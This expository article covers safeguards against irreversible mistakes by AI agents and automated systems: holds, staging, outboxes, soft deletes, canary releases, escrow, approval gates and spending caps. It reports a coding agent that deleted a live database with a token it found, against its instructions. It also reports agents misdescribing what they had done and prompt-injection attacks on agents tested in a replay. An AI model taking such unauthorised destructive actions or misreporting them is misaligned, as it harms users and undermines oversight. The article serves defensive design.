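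No bank can be asked to reverse a payment made on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers share, each keeping its own copy. The computers accept a transfer only if the holder of the coins has signed it with a private key, a secret number. Reversing a transfer requires a second transfer in the opposite direction. Only the recipient can sign that one, even if everyone can see that the first was a mistake.

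In February 2026, a stranger on the social network X asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for 4 units of the cryptocurrency SOL, saying that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of a token called LOBSTAR but sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens, according to SolanaFloor. The tokens were worth about $441,000 at the time. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) cites the case as an example of the risk of irreversible blockchain transactions.

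The agent announced the error itself in a post quoted by ForkLog, saying that it had meant to give a beggar four dollars and putting the loss at a quarter of a million. The recipient might have got less than that for the tokens, because he held 5% of all LOBSTAR, and selling that much of a small token would normally push its price down. But the owner's loss did not depend on the sale price, because the owner had lost control of the tokens and could only ask for them back.

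Blockchain communities have occasionally reversed the effects of recorded transfers. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The program blocked withdrawal of the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to publish software that moved the coins to an account from which investors could reclaim them. Most of the network adopted it in July. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's transfer still stands.

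Reversing one theft therefore took a month and split the currency in two. No network would do this for an agent that overpaid a stranger. Some tokens have an operator that can intervene. For example, the companies behind the two largest dollar-backed tokens can freeze the tokens in a particular account. A payer who uses one of these can appeal to the company, although a freeze alone doesn't return the money.

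The same month as Lobstar Wilde's transfer, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb recovered almost all of a far larger mistaken payment. It had meant to give 249 winners of a promotion a total of 620,000 won, or about $420. Someone entered the wrong unit, and the system credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoins, as Financial News' *Bithumb Sprayed 620,000 'Ghost Coins' with a Single Click* (2026) describes. The bitcoins were worth about $43 billion.

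Bithumb could take back the bitcoins it credited to users by mistake because they existed only in its own records. It held about 40,000 to 50,000 bitcoins in all, according to another Financial News (2026) report, so it could not have sent 620,000 over the blockchain. It made the payout at about 7 p.m., blocked the recipients' trades and withdrawals at 7:40 and recovered 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7%, according to Report.az's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026).

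The remaining 0.3% was 1,788 bitcoins, worth about $120 million. Some of the credited coins reached the market within forty minutes, and the price of bitcoin briefly fell. Four days after the error, 125 bitcoins were still missing, according to The Block's *South Korea launches probe into Bithumb over $43 billion fat-finger incident* (2026). Bithumb was then in much the same position as Citibank and, according to Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026), was considering legal action against users who refused to return what they had received.

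Other customers had sold bitcoin while the price was down, and Bithumb offered them 110% of their losses. South Korea's regulator, the FSC (2026), plans to go further and make exchanges strictly liable for losses caused by their data-processing errors, so users would not have to prove carelessness. It also wants better checks before a payout, including comparison with a ledger. A system that compared the promised 620,000 bitcoins with the 50,000 or fewer that Bithumb owned would have stopped the payment.

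### Physical acts

A machine cannot undo an injury it has caused, so engineers give machines automatic responses meant to limit harm when something goes wrong. These responses can also cause harm if the machine misidentifies what happened.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour, before stopping with her still underneath. She was seriously injured.

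Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, whose January 2024 report explains the second movement. The software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a minor collision like that, and it did so without a human command. The software had not detected that a person was under the car, so it had no basis for treating the pullover as dangerous.

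Pulling over is a sensible rule for most collisions, and city officials had been complaining for months that stalled robotaxis blocked streets and got in the way of fire engines. But a car that moves when it should have stayed put may crush someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane until someone clears it. A car that does not know what it has hit should therefore normally stay where it is and call for help. A blanket rule to stop would also be unsafe, because stopping in some places, such as on a railway crossing, can be deadly.

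Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars that November. The update made them stay still after this kind of collision to prevent further injuries. The woman the car had dragged could only be treated and compensated, and she reached a settlement with the company. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to a federal regulator, which later fined it $1.5 million. California had already suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

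Cruise could easily fix its software, but the injury was permanent. The damage from the July 2024 incident at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike was fully repairable, but the fix could not reach the computers that needed it.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and it starts early each time the computer boots. At 4:09 a.m. UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a small file of new detection rules. One rule looked for a twenty-first item in a list of only twenty. Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed, and because it runs at that level, Windows crashed too.

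CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later and sent a good one in its place. Computers that had not yet received the faulty version were safe, but on those that had, Falcon loaded it at each restart and usually crashed Windows again before the replacement could arrive. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the computers that crashed belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

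The company had a good copy of the earlier state and the authority to install it, but no working connection to the machines. A person had to go to many of them, start Windows in a basic mode that didn't load Falcon, delete one file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some administrators found that their keys were on servers that had also crashed. Even at ten minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours. Some machines probably needed less work, because repeated restarts occasionally gave the new file time to arrive.

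CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 25 July. Deleting the file restored the computers but did not undo the effects of the outage. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and said the disruption cost it $500 million. Its passengers could get refunds, but these could not reverse the delay to an operation or let someone attend a wedding they had missed.

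## Holding an action back before it takes effect

CrowdStrike could have prevented the whole outage by finding the fault before the file went out. An operator can create a chance to find such faults by delaying an agent's actions until a person or program has checked them, or until a fixed time has passed.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before AI agents, while designing programs that survive crashes. Such a program periodically saves a copy of its state and restarts from the latest copy after a crash. This works well for anything inside the computer. But *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) points out that a printer can't undo a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out.

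Suppose a cash machine saves its state at 10:00, pays a customer €100 at 10:04 and crashes at 10:05. It restarts from the 10:00 copy, which has no record of the withdrawal. The customer has the €100, but the account still shows the full balance.

Avoiding this is called the output commit problem. A system must not release an output until the state that produced it is guaranteed to be recoverable. After that point, no crash can force the system back to a time before the output. The cash machine follows this rule if it saves the new balance before it opens the drawer. Waiting adds latency, the extra time between the program issuing an output and the outside world receiving it.

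Recording an action before performing it can still leave the record wrong if the system crashes between the two steps. If a cash machine records the payment and crashes before opening the drawer, the customer is charged for cash that never came out. If it opens the drawer first and crashes before recording the payment, it may pay twice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders in software for running agents by causing a failure between the two steps. Performing the action first led to an inconsistency in 90 cases, and recording it first did so in 93.

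The usual way to prevent a repeated action is for the outside service to recognise a duplicate request and ignore it. This works for an ordinary program, which sends the same request again after a restart. But an agent writes a new request, and *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which the new version differed enough to get past the duplicate check.

A program that only has to survive crashes can release its output as soon as its state is safely on disk, which takes milliseconds. An agent's operator also has to allow for mistakes, and can never be certain that no one will find one later. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015), a study of faults inside processors, explains that outputs can be held up for a long time unless the system detects errors quickly. Designers of agent systems therefore settle for a check that catches many mistakes, or a wait long enough for someone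 to notice most of them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small American company, lost its database on 24 April 2026 because one way of deleting it had no waiting period. Car rental firms use the company's software for bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

Its founder describes what happened in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, the program Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a login credential that did not match. It then took three steps that nobody had asked for:

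1. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
2. It looked for an access token, a stored key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send one deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API), through which programs give the company instructions.

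Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. The whole sequence took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation fits the events, but the model composed it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request. The agent's written instructions already prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked.

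A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's dashboard, its customer website, would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API had no such window because, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, automated scripts relied on it to carry out any authorised request immediately. Simplified code in Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, deletes a volume at once unless the caller asks for a delay. The agent used an older route, which may not have run that code, but in both cases the delay depended on how the request arrived, when it should have applied to every deletion.

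On Saturday morning, customers were at the rental counters and the firms had no record of who they were. The volume's backups had apparently disappeared with it, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some firms that had signed up with him more recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

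More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. It later recovered the data, as Crane announced on Monday 27 April. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway said that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that it keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. The deletion was therefore R3, hard to recover, on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, although for three days Crane had good reason to think it was R4.

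Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but admitted that the page for creating tokens didn't make that choice obvious.

Railway then announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The company now delays deleting the backups too. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of finding the damage, so even a delay of a few hours would probably have spared him the weekend's disruption.

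The change helps only Railway's customers. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July another agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, if a user starts reading the agent's messages after one minute, more than half of the files are already deleted.

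### Staging

Staging means collecting proposed changes so that someone can review or drop them before any takes effect. Railway's dashboard works this way, and Railway's *Staged Changes* describes the steps:

1. Each change a user makes goes onto a list, and the running system stays as it was.
2. The user opens the list and sees the old and new value of everything that would change.
3. The user can discard any single change.
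4. The user deploys the rest, and only then do they take effect.

A month after the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer wrote on the company's forum that Railway's own AI agent had wiped a live database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). The customer had asked the agent why the database had crashed. The agent suggested that the volume might be corrupted, said it had erased the volume and made a new one, and advised restoring a backup, which the customer did not have.

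Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". It said that neither had taken effect, so the data should still be on the original volume, and that the database was down only because of the original crash. The evidence is thin, because the customer never confirmed this and the forum closed the thread automatically. If the bot was right, the customer had only a scare from the kind of mistake that disrupted PocketOS for a weekend, because staging held the changes back. The scare came partly from the agent, which had described a proposed deletion as finished. An agent that works through staging needs to report which of its changes have not yet been applied.

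Staging is harder when the mistake isn't visible in any one change. Suppose an agent investigates a service failure. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs and telling colleagues about a failure are both normal, but together they may expose the key if the summary includes it.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that stages a whole task and judges it at the end. It works in three phases:

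1. **Prepare.** The agent's file changes go to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions go to a holding area. The system also records which results the agent used to produce each later one.
2. **Validate.** The system checks all the changes and waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
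3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, the system copies the changes to the real files and releases the actions. If it fails, the system throws the shadow copy away and cancels the actions.

In one test, an agent's cleanup command affected only a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a rule limiting access by folder would have permitted it. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy first, counted the deleted files, and discarded all the changes because the count exceeded the operator's limit.

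The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as rules for individual tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. The result demonstrates the method well but doesn't estimate how it would do in an office, because the researchers built the tasks around risks that spread over several steps, the kind Cordon looks for.

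A shadow copy works only for things the system can copy. If a tool changes something through a channel that Cordon does not control, Cordon has to block the call or record that it can no longer undo the change. Staging also fails when the agent needs a real answer before it can continue. An agent planning a trip can't choose a hotel until the airline has confirmed the flight, and the airline confirms only real bookings. The operator then has to divide the task into parts and commit them one at a time, and the flight has to be cancelled if the hotel can't be booked.

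### Outboxes

An outbox holds messages, payments and other outside actions until they pass a check. Cordon's holding area is one, and it works like this:

1. When the agent calls a tool to send something, the system writes an entry with the recipient, the contents, the results that the contents came from and an idempotency id. It marks the entry as pending.
2. At the end of the task the system checks every pending entry, and asks a person about any that need approval.
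3. It sends the entries that pass and cancels the rest, recording what happened to each.
4. After a crash, it leaves pending entries pending. If an entry may already have gone out, it doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed. Unclear cases go to a person.

The last step is a cautious way to handle the gap between taking an action and recording it. A message may occasionally not go out, but that is better than a second payment, because a person can send the message later but can't take back the payment.

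An outbox would have given the shop from the first example two chances to stop its mistakes. A program could compare the mistyped email address with the one in the customer's order, and refuse to attach a file from the staff folder to a customer's email. The outbox also shows actions together. One €80 refund looks normal, but 3,600 of them in an hour, totaling €288,000, would look suspicious.

A check can catch only the errors it is designed to detect. If the shop's own records had the wrong address for Ms Novak, that address would pass the comparison.

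An action can also go out of date while it waits. An agent may approve a file for release because it passed a test, and someone may rerun the test during the wait and see it fail. A simple guard would cancel any action if the record it relied on has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) show in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this can cancel actions that are still safe. An auditor's note, for example, changes the record but leaves the file just as fit for release. A better guard checks the condition itself, such as whether the latest test passed, just before the action takes effect. This check matters more for longer holds.

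### Soft delete

With a soft delete, a system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed time. Railway's version for volumes goes through these steps, as Abdelwahab describes them:

1. The server checks that the user may delete the volume. For a destructive change made on the dashboard, the user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account has one.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
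3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours run out.
5. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

If the process fails partway, the system clears the deletion time and reports the error, so the data stays in place.

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, calls soft deletes the first layer of defence against data loss and backups the second. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system at Facebook, which helped the company recover users' data after tens of mistaken deletions.

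Facebook needed the system because even careful people make mistakes about what to delete. Its developers have to specify, for instance, whether deleting a comment should also delete the photo attached to it, which may belong to someone else. An expert reviewed 334 such decisions and found eight wrong, or 2.4%. Developers were making about a hundred a day, so at that error rate two or three a day would have been wrong. The mistakes were split fairly evenly between deleting too much and deleting too little.

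Keeping deleted data reduces privacy. A user who deletes an embarrassing photo wants it gone, and a company that soft-deletes a leaked medical record still has the record. Facebook's policy at the time was to finish deletions within 90 days, after which copies could remain in backups for up to 90 more. An operator therefore can't choose a very long window for everything.

Data may also be unusable while its deletion is pending. In August 2026 a Railway user couldn't connect a volume to a program, and the support bot explained in *Volume mount not appearing in container* (2026) that the volume was scheduled for deletion. The user's 32 megabytes of data were intact, and cancelling the deletion would make them accessible again. The company had emailed the administrators, but the user had evidently not connected the email with the fault.

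Another user did read the notice and then asked in *Invisible STAGED EnvironmentPatch cannot be reviewed or discarded* whether the deletion was already under way or still needed someone to apply it. The question was reasonable because the service has both staged changes, which take effect only if someone applies them, and delayed deletions, which go ahead unless someone stops them. If a notice doesn't make clear which one it describes, someone can lose data by waiting.

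A delay also does little good if the agent can skip it. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait for deleting whole projects, but also offered a "force delete" for users who were sure. An agent trying to remove an obstacle might be sure enough to use it, so only an account that the agent can't use should be able to shorten the wait.

### How long to wait

The right length depends mainly on how long people take to notice a mistake. Suppose they take six hours on average, and that the chance of noticing in the next minute is always the same, however long the mistake has already gone unseen. The times then follow an exponential distribution. If T is the average time to notice, the share of mistakes that someone notices within a window of length t is

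share = 1 − e^(−t/T)

When T is 6 hours (21,600 seconds), a 30-second window gives a t/T of 30/21,600 and a share of about 0.14%. A 48-hour window gives a t/T of 8 and a share of 99.97%.

| Window | Share of mistakes noticed in time |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.14% |
| 10 minutes | 2.7% |
| 1 hour | 15% |
| 6 hours | 63% |
| 24 hours | 98.2% |
| 48 hours | 99.97% |

Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. This works for people because they often notice a missing attachment right after pressing send. When an agent sends a message, nobody is watching at that moment, so the same delay is almost useless.

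The formula assumes that all mistakes come to light at the same rate, but real ones don't. In Google's study of 19 of its own data recoveries, the most difficult cases involved slow damage that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. Suppose that 90% of mistakes take an average of six hours to notice, and the other 10% take an average of 30 days. A 48-hour window then catches 90.6%. Doubling it to 96 hours raises the figure to only 91.2%, because nearly all the remaining mistakes are slow ones. An operator needs backups for those, or a check that actively looks for damage.

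An agent's mistakes may take a long time to show, even within one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure a further 67% of the run later. In a ten-hour task, the error would come just before the end of the second hour and the failure nearly seven hours after that, long after a one-hour hold had expired. The figures come from an AI model's reading of the records, and mostly from short question-answering tasks, but they favour holding actions until the end of a task over releasing them after a fixed time.

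The hold also has to leave time for recovery. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) gives a restore speed of about 10 million files an hour, so restoring a billion files takes around four days. With a seven-day window, someone has to notice the deletion within about the first three days.

On the other side is the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, L the loss if the mistake takes effect and c the cost of each hour's delay. The expected cost of a window of length t is

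cost = c × t + p × L × e^(−t/T)

The first part grows with the wait and the second shrinks. The total is lowest at

t = T × ln(p × L / (c × T))

as long as p × L is greater than c × T. If it is not, the cheapest choice is not to wait at all.

In one invented example, a database deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake, a mistake would cost €100,000, and delaying the deletion costs 10 cents an hour in storage. The best delay is about 31 hours, which cuts the expected cost from €100 to less than €4. In a second invented example, a message telling a customer when a parcel will arrive has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, a wrong message costs €50, and each hour of delay costs €1 in handling calls from customers. Even a 30-second hold then costs more than it saves. Operators can estimate their own numbers well enough to see which example an action resembles.

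The formula is a poor guide when a mistake, such as disclosing a patient's diagnosis, causes harm that money can't repair, because any value chosen for L is arbitrary. If nobody is likely to notice the mistake until the message has arrived, checking the contents is more useful than waiting.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

Software companies often install an update on a small share of computers before the rest, which is called gradual release, or a canary release. The usual steps are:

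1. Install the update on the company's own machines.
2. Install it on a small group outside, perhaps 1% of users.
3. Watch for crashes and complaints for a set time, and compare the group with computers that still have the old version.
4. If nothing is wrong, move on to larger groups. If something is, stop and put the old version back.

CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it would have seen the crashes within minutes. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such files in stages.

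Gradual release does not prevent harm to the first group, and it can miss faults that are rare or slow. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has a 63% chance of showing at least one crash, and a trial needs about 3,000 computers to reach 95%. A fault that corrupts files slowly may not show up in an hour-long trial.

The first group also has to use the new software for real. According to the SEC, Knight Capital installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the code did not handle live orders until the new service opened on 1 August 2012, when all the servers started together, so installing it in stages did not test how it would behave in live trading.

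The same approach suits agents that do one thing many times. An agent with 3,600 refunds to make could send ten, wait while someone compares them with the orders, then send a hundred, and then the rest. If it was picking customers by surname alone, the shop would probably lose a few hundred euros instead of €288,000. Someone has to make the comparison because people who receive money by mistake are slow to report it.

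### When nobody can wait

Some actions lose their value if they are delayed, sometimes by only a few seconds. A trading program that holds an order for 30 seconds may miss its price, and a market maker that delays withdrawing an old quote will lose money to faster traders. In cyber defence, a program that waits an hour for permission to stop an intruder from copying a company's files may act only after the files have been copied.

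A defender can often act at once by choosing a reversible step. A program that suspects an intruder can disconnect the computer from the network without wiping it, or lock an account without deleting it. If the alarm was false, an administrator reconnects the machine. But a hospital may need the machine during those minutes, so it makes sense to exempt a few critical systems and have a person decide whether to disconnect them.

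CrowdStrike's files defended against cyberattacks, so the company had a reason to send them everywhere quickly. In a gradual release, the last computers to receive a file stay exposed to new attacks for longer. Even so, a delay of an hour or two would often be worth the risk of an attack on some customers, because a faulty file sent to everyone at once could stop every customer's computers.

Stock exchanges take another approach, which is to delay when a trade becomes final. A trade executes in a fraction of a second and settles a day later, and the exchange can cancel it in between without slowing trading.

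Escrow can do the same for an agent's payments. A third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met:

1. The buyer and seller agree what the seller must deliver, by when, and how long the buyer has to complain.
2. The buyer pays the escrow holder, which tells the seller that the money has arrived.
3. The seller delivers.
4. If the buyer accepts the goods, or the time for complaints runs out, the holder pays the seller.
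5. If the buyer complains in time, the holder keeps the money until the two agree or an arbitrator decides.

An agent could pay into escrow in seconds, and the seller could start work at once because the money is there. The agent's owner would still have days to discover that the shop was fraudulent. Escrow also helps with payments to the wrong person. If the shop's refund could leave escrow only when the recipient entered the right order number, the wrong Ms Novak would never have received the €80.

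On a blockchain, a program can take the place of the third party. Lobstar Wilde's owner could have kept the agent's coins in an account whose rules delayed any large transfer by a day and let the owner cancel it in that time. The agent could still have sent a stranger four dollars immediately, but not all its coins. A similar rule made it possible to rescue the investors in The DAO.

The wait disadvantages someone in all these arrangements, and in escrow it is the seller. A shop that takes €10,000 a day and receives its money 48 hours late has €20,000 tied up. A seller who can't afford that will charge more or refuse escrow. The seller also needs to know that the buyer can't cancel on a whim, so the conditions for cancelling have to be narrow. They may not cover a mistake such as an agent ordering 100 lamps instead of one.

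Escrow is also weakest when the seller delivers information. If an agent buys a market report and the agent's owner rejects the purchase the next day, the escrow holder can return the money, but the owner has already read the report. Data sellers therefore have good reason to insist on payments that are final immediately.

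## Limits and approvals for actions that cannot be undone

A waiting period does not help when an action has to be final at once, as with the purchase of a market report, or when nobody could notice the mistake before it caused harm, so an operator has to constrain such actions in advance. An approval gate holds a tool call until a person agrees to it. A cap limits how much an agent can spend, send or delete in total. Narrow access rights prevent the agent from taking some actions at all.

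### Approval gates

A gate that asked about every call would be useless, because agents make hundreds of calls and most of them only read. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that checks each call in this order:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions through without a question.
3. A person decides everything else.

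The operator of an agent writes its rules by asking whether each action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. A shop, for example, could forbid its agent to attach staff files to outgoing email, let it read orders freely, and require the owner's approval for refunds. Coarse rules block some harmless actions, and very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

Waghmare and Sufi's gate requires human approval for any action rated R2 or higher on their five-level reversibility scale. It also tracks what the agent has read, because reading data can raise a later call's rating to R4.

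To see what such a gate would do, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs that other researchers had made with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the call that carried it out. They compared three rules:

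| When the gate asks | Attack calls it would have paused | Requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| From R2 upwards, tracking what the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

Whether the tracking gate pauses the 11 extra attack calls depends on how it treats visits to web pages. Opening a page can leak private data, because the address an agent requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate paused only 18 of the 29 calls.

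In ordinary runs, the tracking gate made nine more requests than the simple rule, about 0.5% more. With either one, the user would have faced roughly one request for every five calls, and only about 15% of the successful ordinary runs would have finished without a request.

The replay also can't show that the gate prevents harm. Nobody saw the requests, and a person who approved all 29 attack calls would have stopped none. A refusal might also have changed what the agent did next, but the recordings continued regardless. The count excludes the other 18 successful attacks because the researchers could not tie them to a particular call, so the gate's true coverage could be as low as 29 of 47, or 62%.

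### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands and file changes by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate isn't alarming by itself, and Anthropic also ran an experiment.

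In one experiment, 1,053 professional testers took part in what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%.

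If people had reviewed the 29 attack calls in the replay with the same care as the testers, they would have refused about four. The comparison is rough because the commands were different and the testers had no projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline within a session, because testers who had seen 50 requests worked under the same conditions as those who had seen five.

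The classifier did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% (about nine) of a test set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that new interactive sessions now start with the classifier, rather than the user, reviewing actions, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

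Many experienced users have stopped reviewing each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one user message.

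Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which is consistent with this interpretation.

Alternatively, users may get used to the agent and stop checking. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and an interruption reflects only what a user noticed. If a turn without approvals contains more actions, users may interrupt more turns while catching a smaller share of the mistakes. About one in six interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may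 come from users switching to the setting they prefer. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

The figures fit both readings, and no one has measured how many harmful actions each group missed. Watching, even when done well, is also a poor safeguard for an irreversible action, because users may regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of five of the 30 agents it covered could not easily step in until the agent had finished.

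### Making approvals effective

If reviewers approve whatever they see, the agent is in effect acting alone, even if the operator's policy requires approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the request shows what the action will affect. It also recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and setting the system to block them if a reviewer approves them.

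A few planted proposals can expose a careless reviewer. Someone who catches 13.6% of errors would catch about three of 20. A perfect score proves less, because a reviewer who catches 86% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.049

Operators can also ask for approval less often and cover more with each request. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of single requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it does show that they read plans. For a mailing of 100 emails, the shop's owner could approve the text and the address list once.

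An approval request should state the consequence, such as "This deletes the live database and its backups", and the operator's software, not the agent, should write that sentence. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy will describe the action as deleting a test copy. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to make a bad decision.

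### Caps on total exposure

A cap works even when nobody is paying attention. The best-developed example is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that "systematically limit the financial exposure" of the broker. As the SEC summarises the rule, they must stop an order from entering the market if it:

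- would take a customer or the broker as a whole over a credit or capital limit set beforehand
- exceeds reasonable limits on price or size, either alone or together with other orders sent within a short time
- appears to duplicate another order

The limit on the total matters most for automated systems, because a faulty program can do great damage with orders that each look normal. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account that filled with unwanted shares in 2012, but the SEC found that Knight had not linked the limit to anything that blocked orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program almost at once. The firm might have needed a higher limit to avoid halting normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. At the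 rate Knight lost money, the loss would have been about $7 million instead of $460 million.

The same check suits an agent that makes payments. Before each one, a program outside the agent's control tests whether

paid + pending + new payment ≤ limit

If the shop sets a limit of €800 an hour, an agent that issues one €80 refund a second has to stop after ten seconds instead of paying out €288,000 in that hour. The limit resets every hour, so the agent could still pay out €8,000 over a ten-hour night. The shop needs a daily limit as well.

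A spending limit has to count pending payments as well as completed ones. Suppose the limit is €800, the shop has paid out €720, and two copies of the agent are working at once. If each copy checks only completed payments, each can send another €80, and the total reaches €880. The program has to reserve the amount against the limit before it sends the payment. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits with the same gap, which ignored orders that had not yet been filled.

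Operators can also set caps on, for example, how many files an agent deletes or how many strangers it writes to. This requires a running total, but 12 of the 30 products in the index either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them once they reached a limit on requests.

Caps also fail if firms set them badly. Fifteen years after the rule took effect, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still reports that some brokers lack reasonable limits on orders, capital and credit. It adds that some leave certain types of order out of their checks, and others rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them. A firm that raises a limit for one busy day may also forget to lower it, and FINRA recommends documenting each increase and restoring the original limit.

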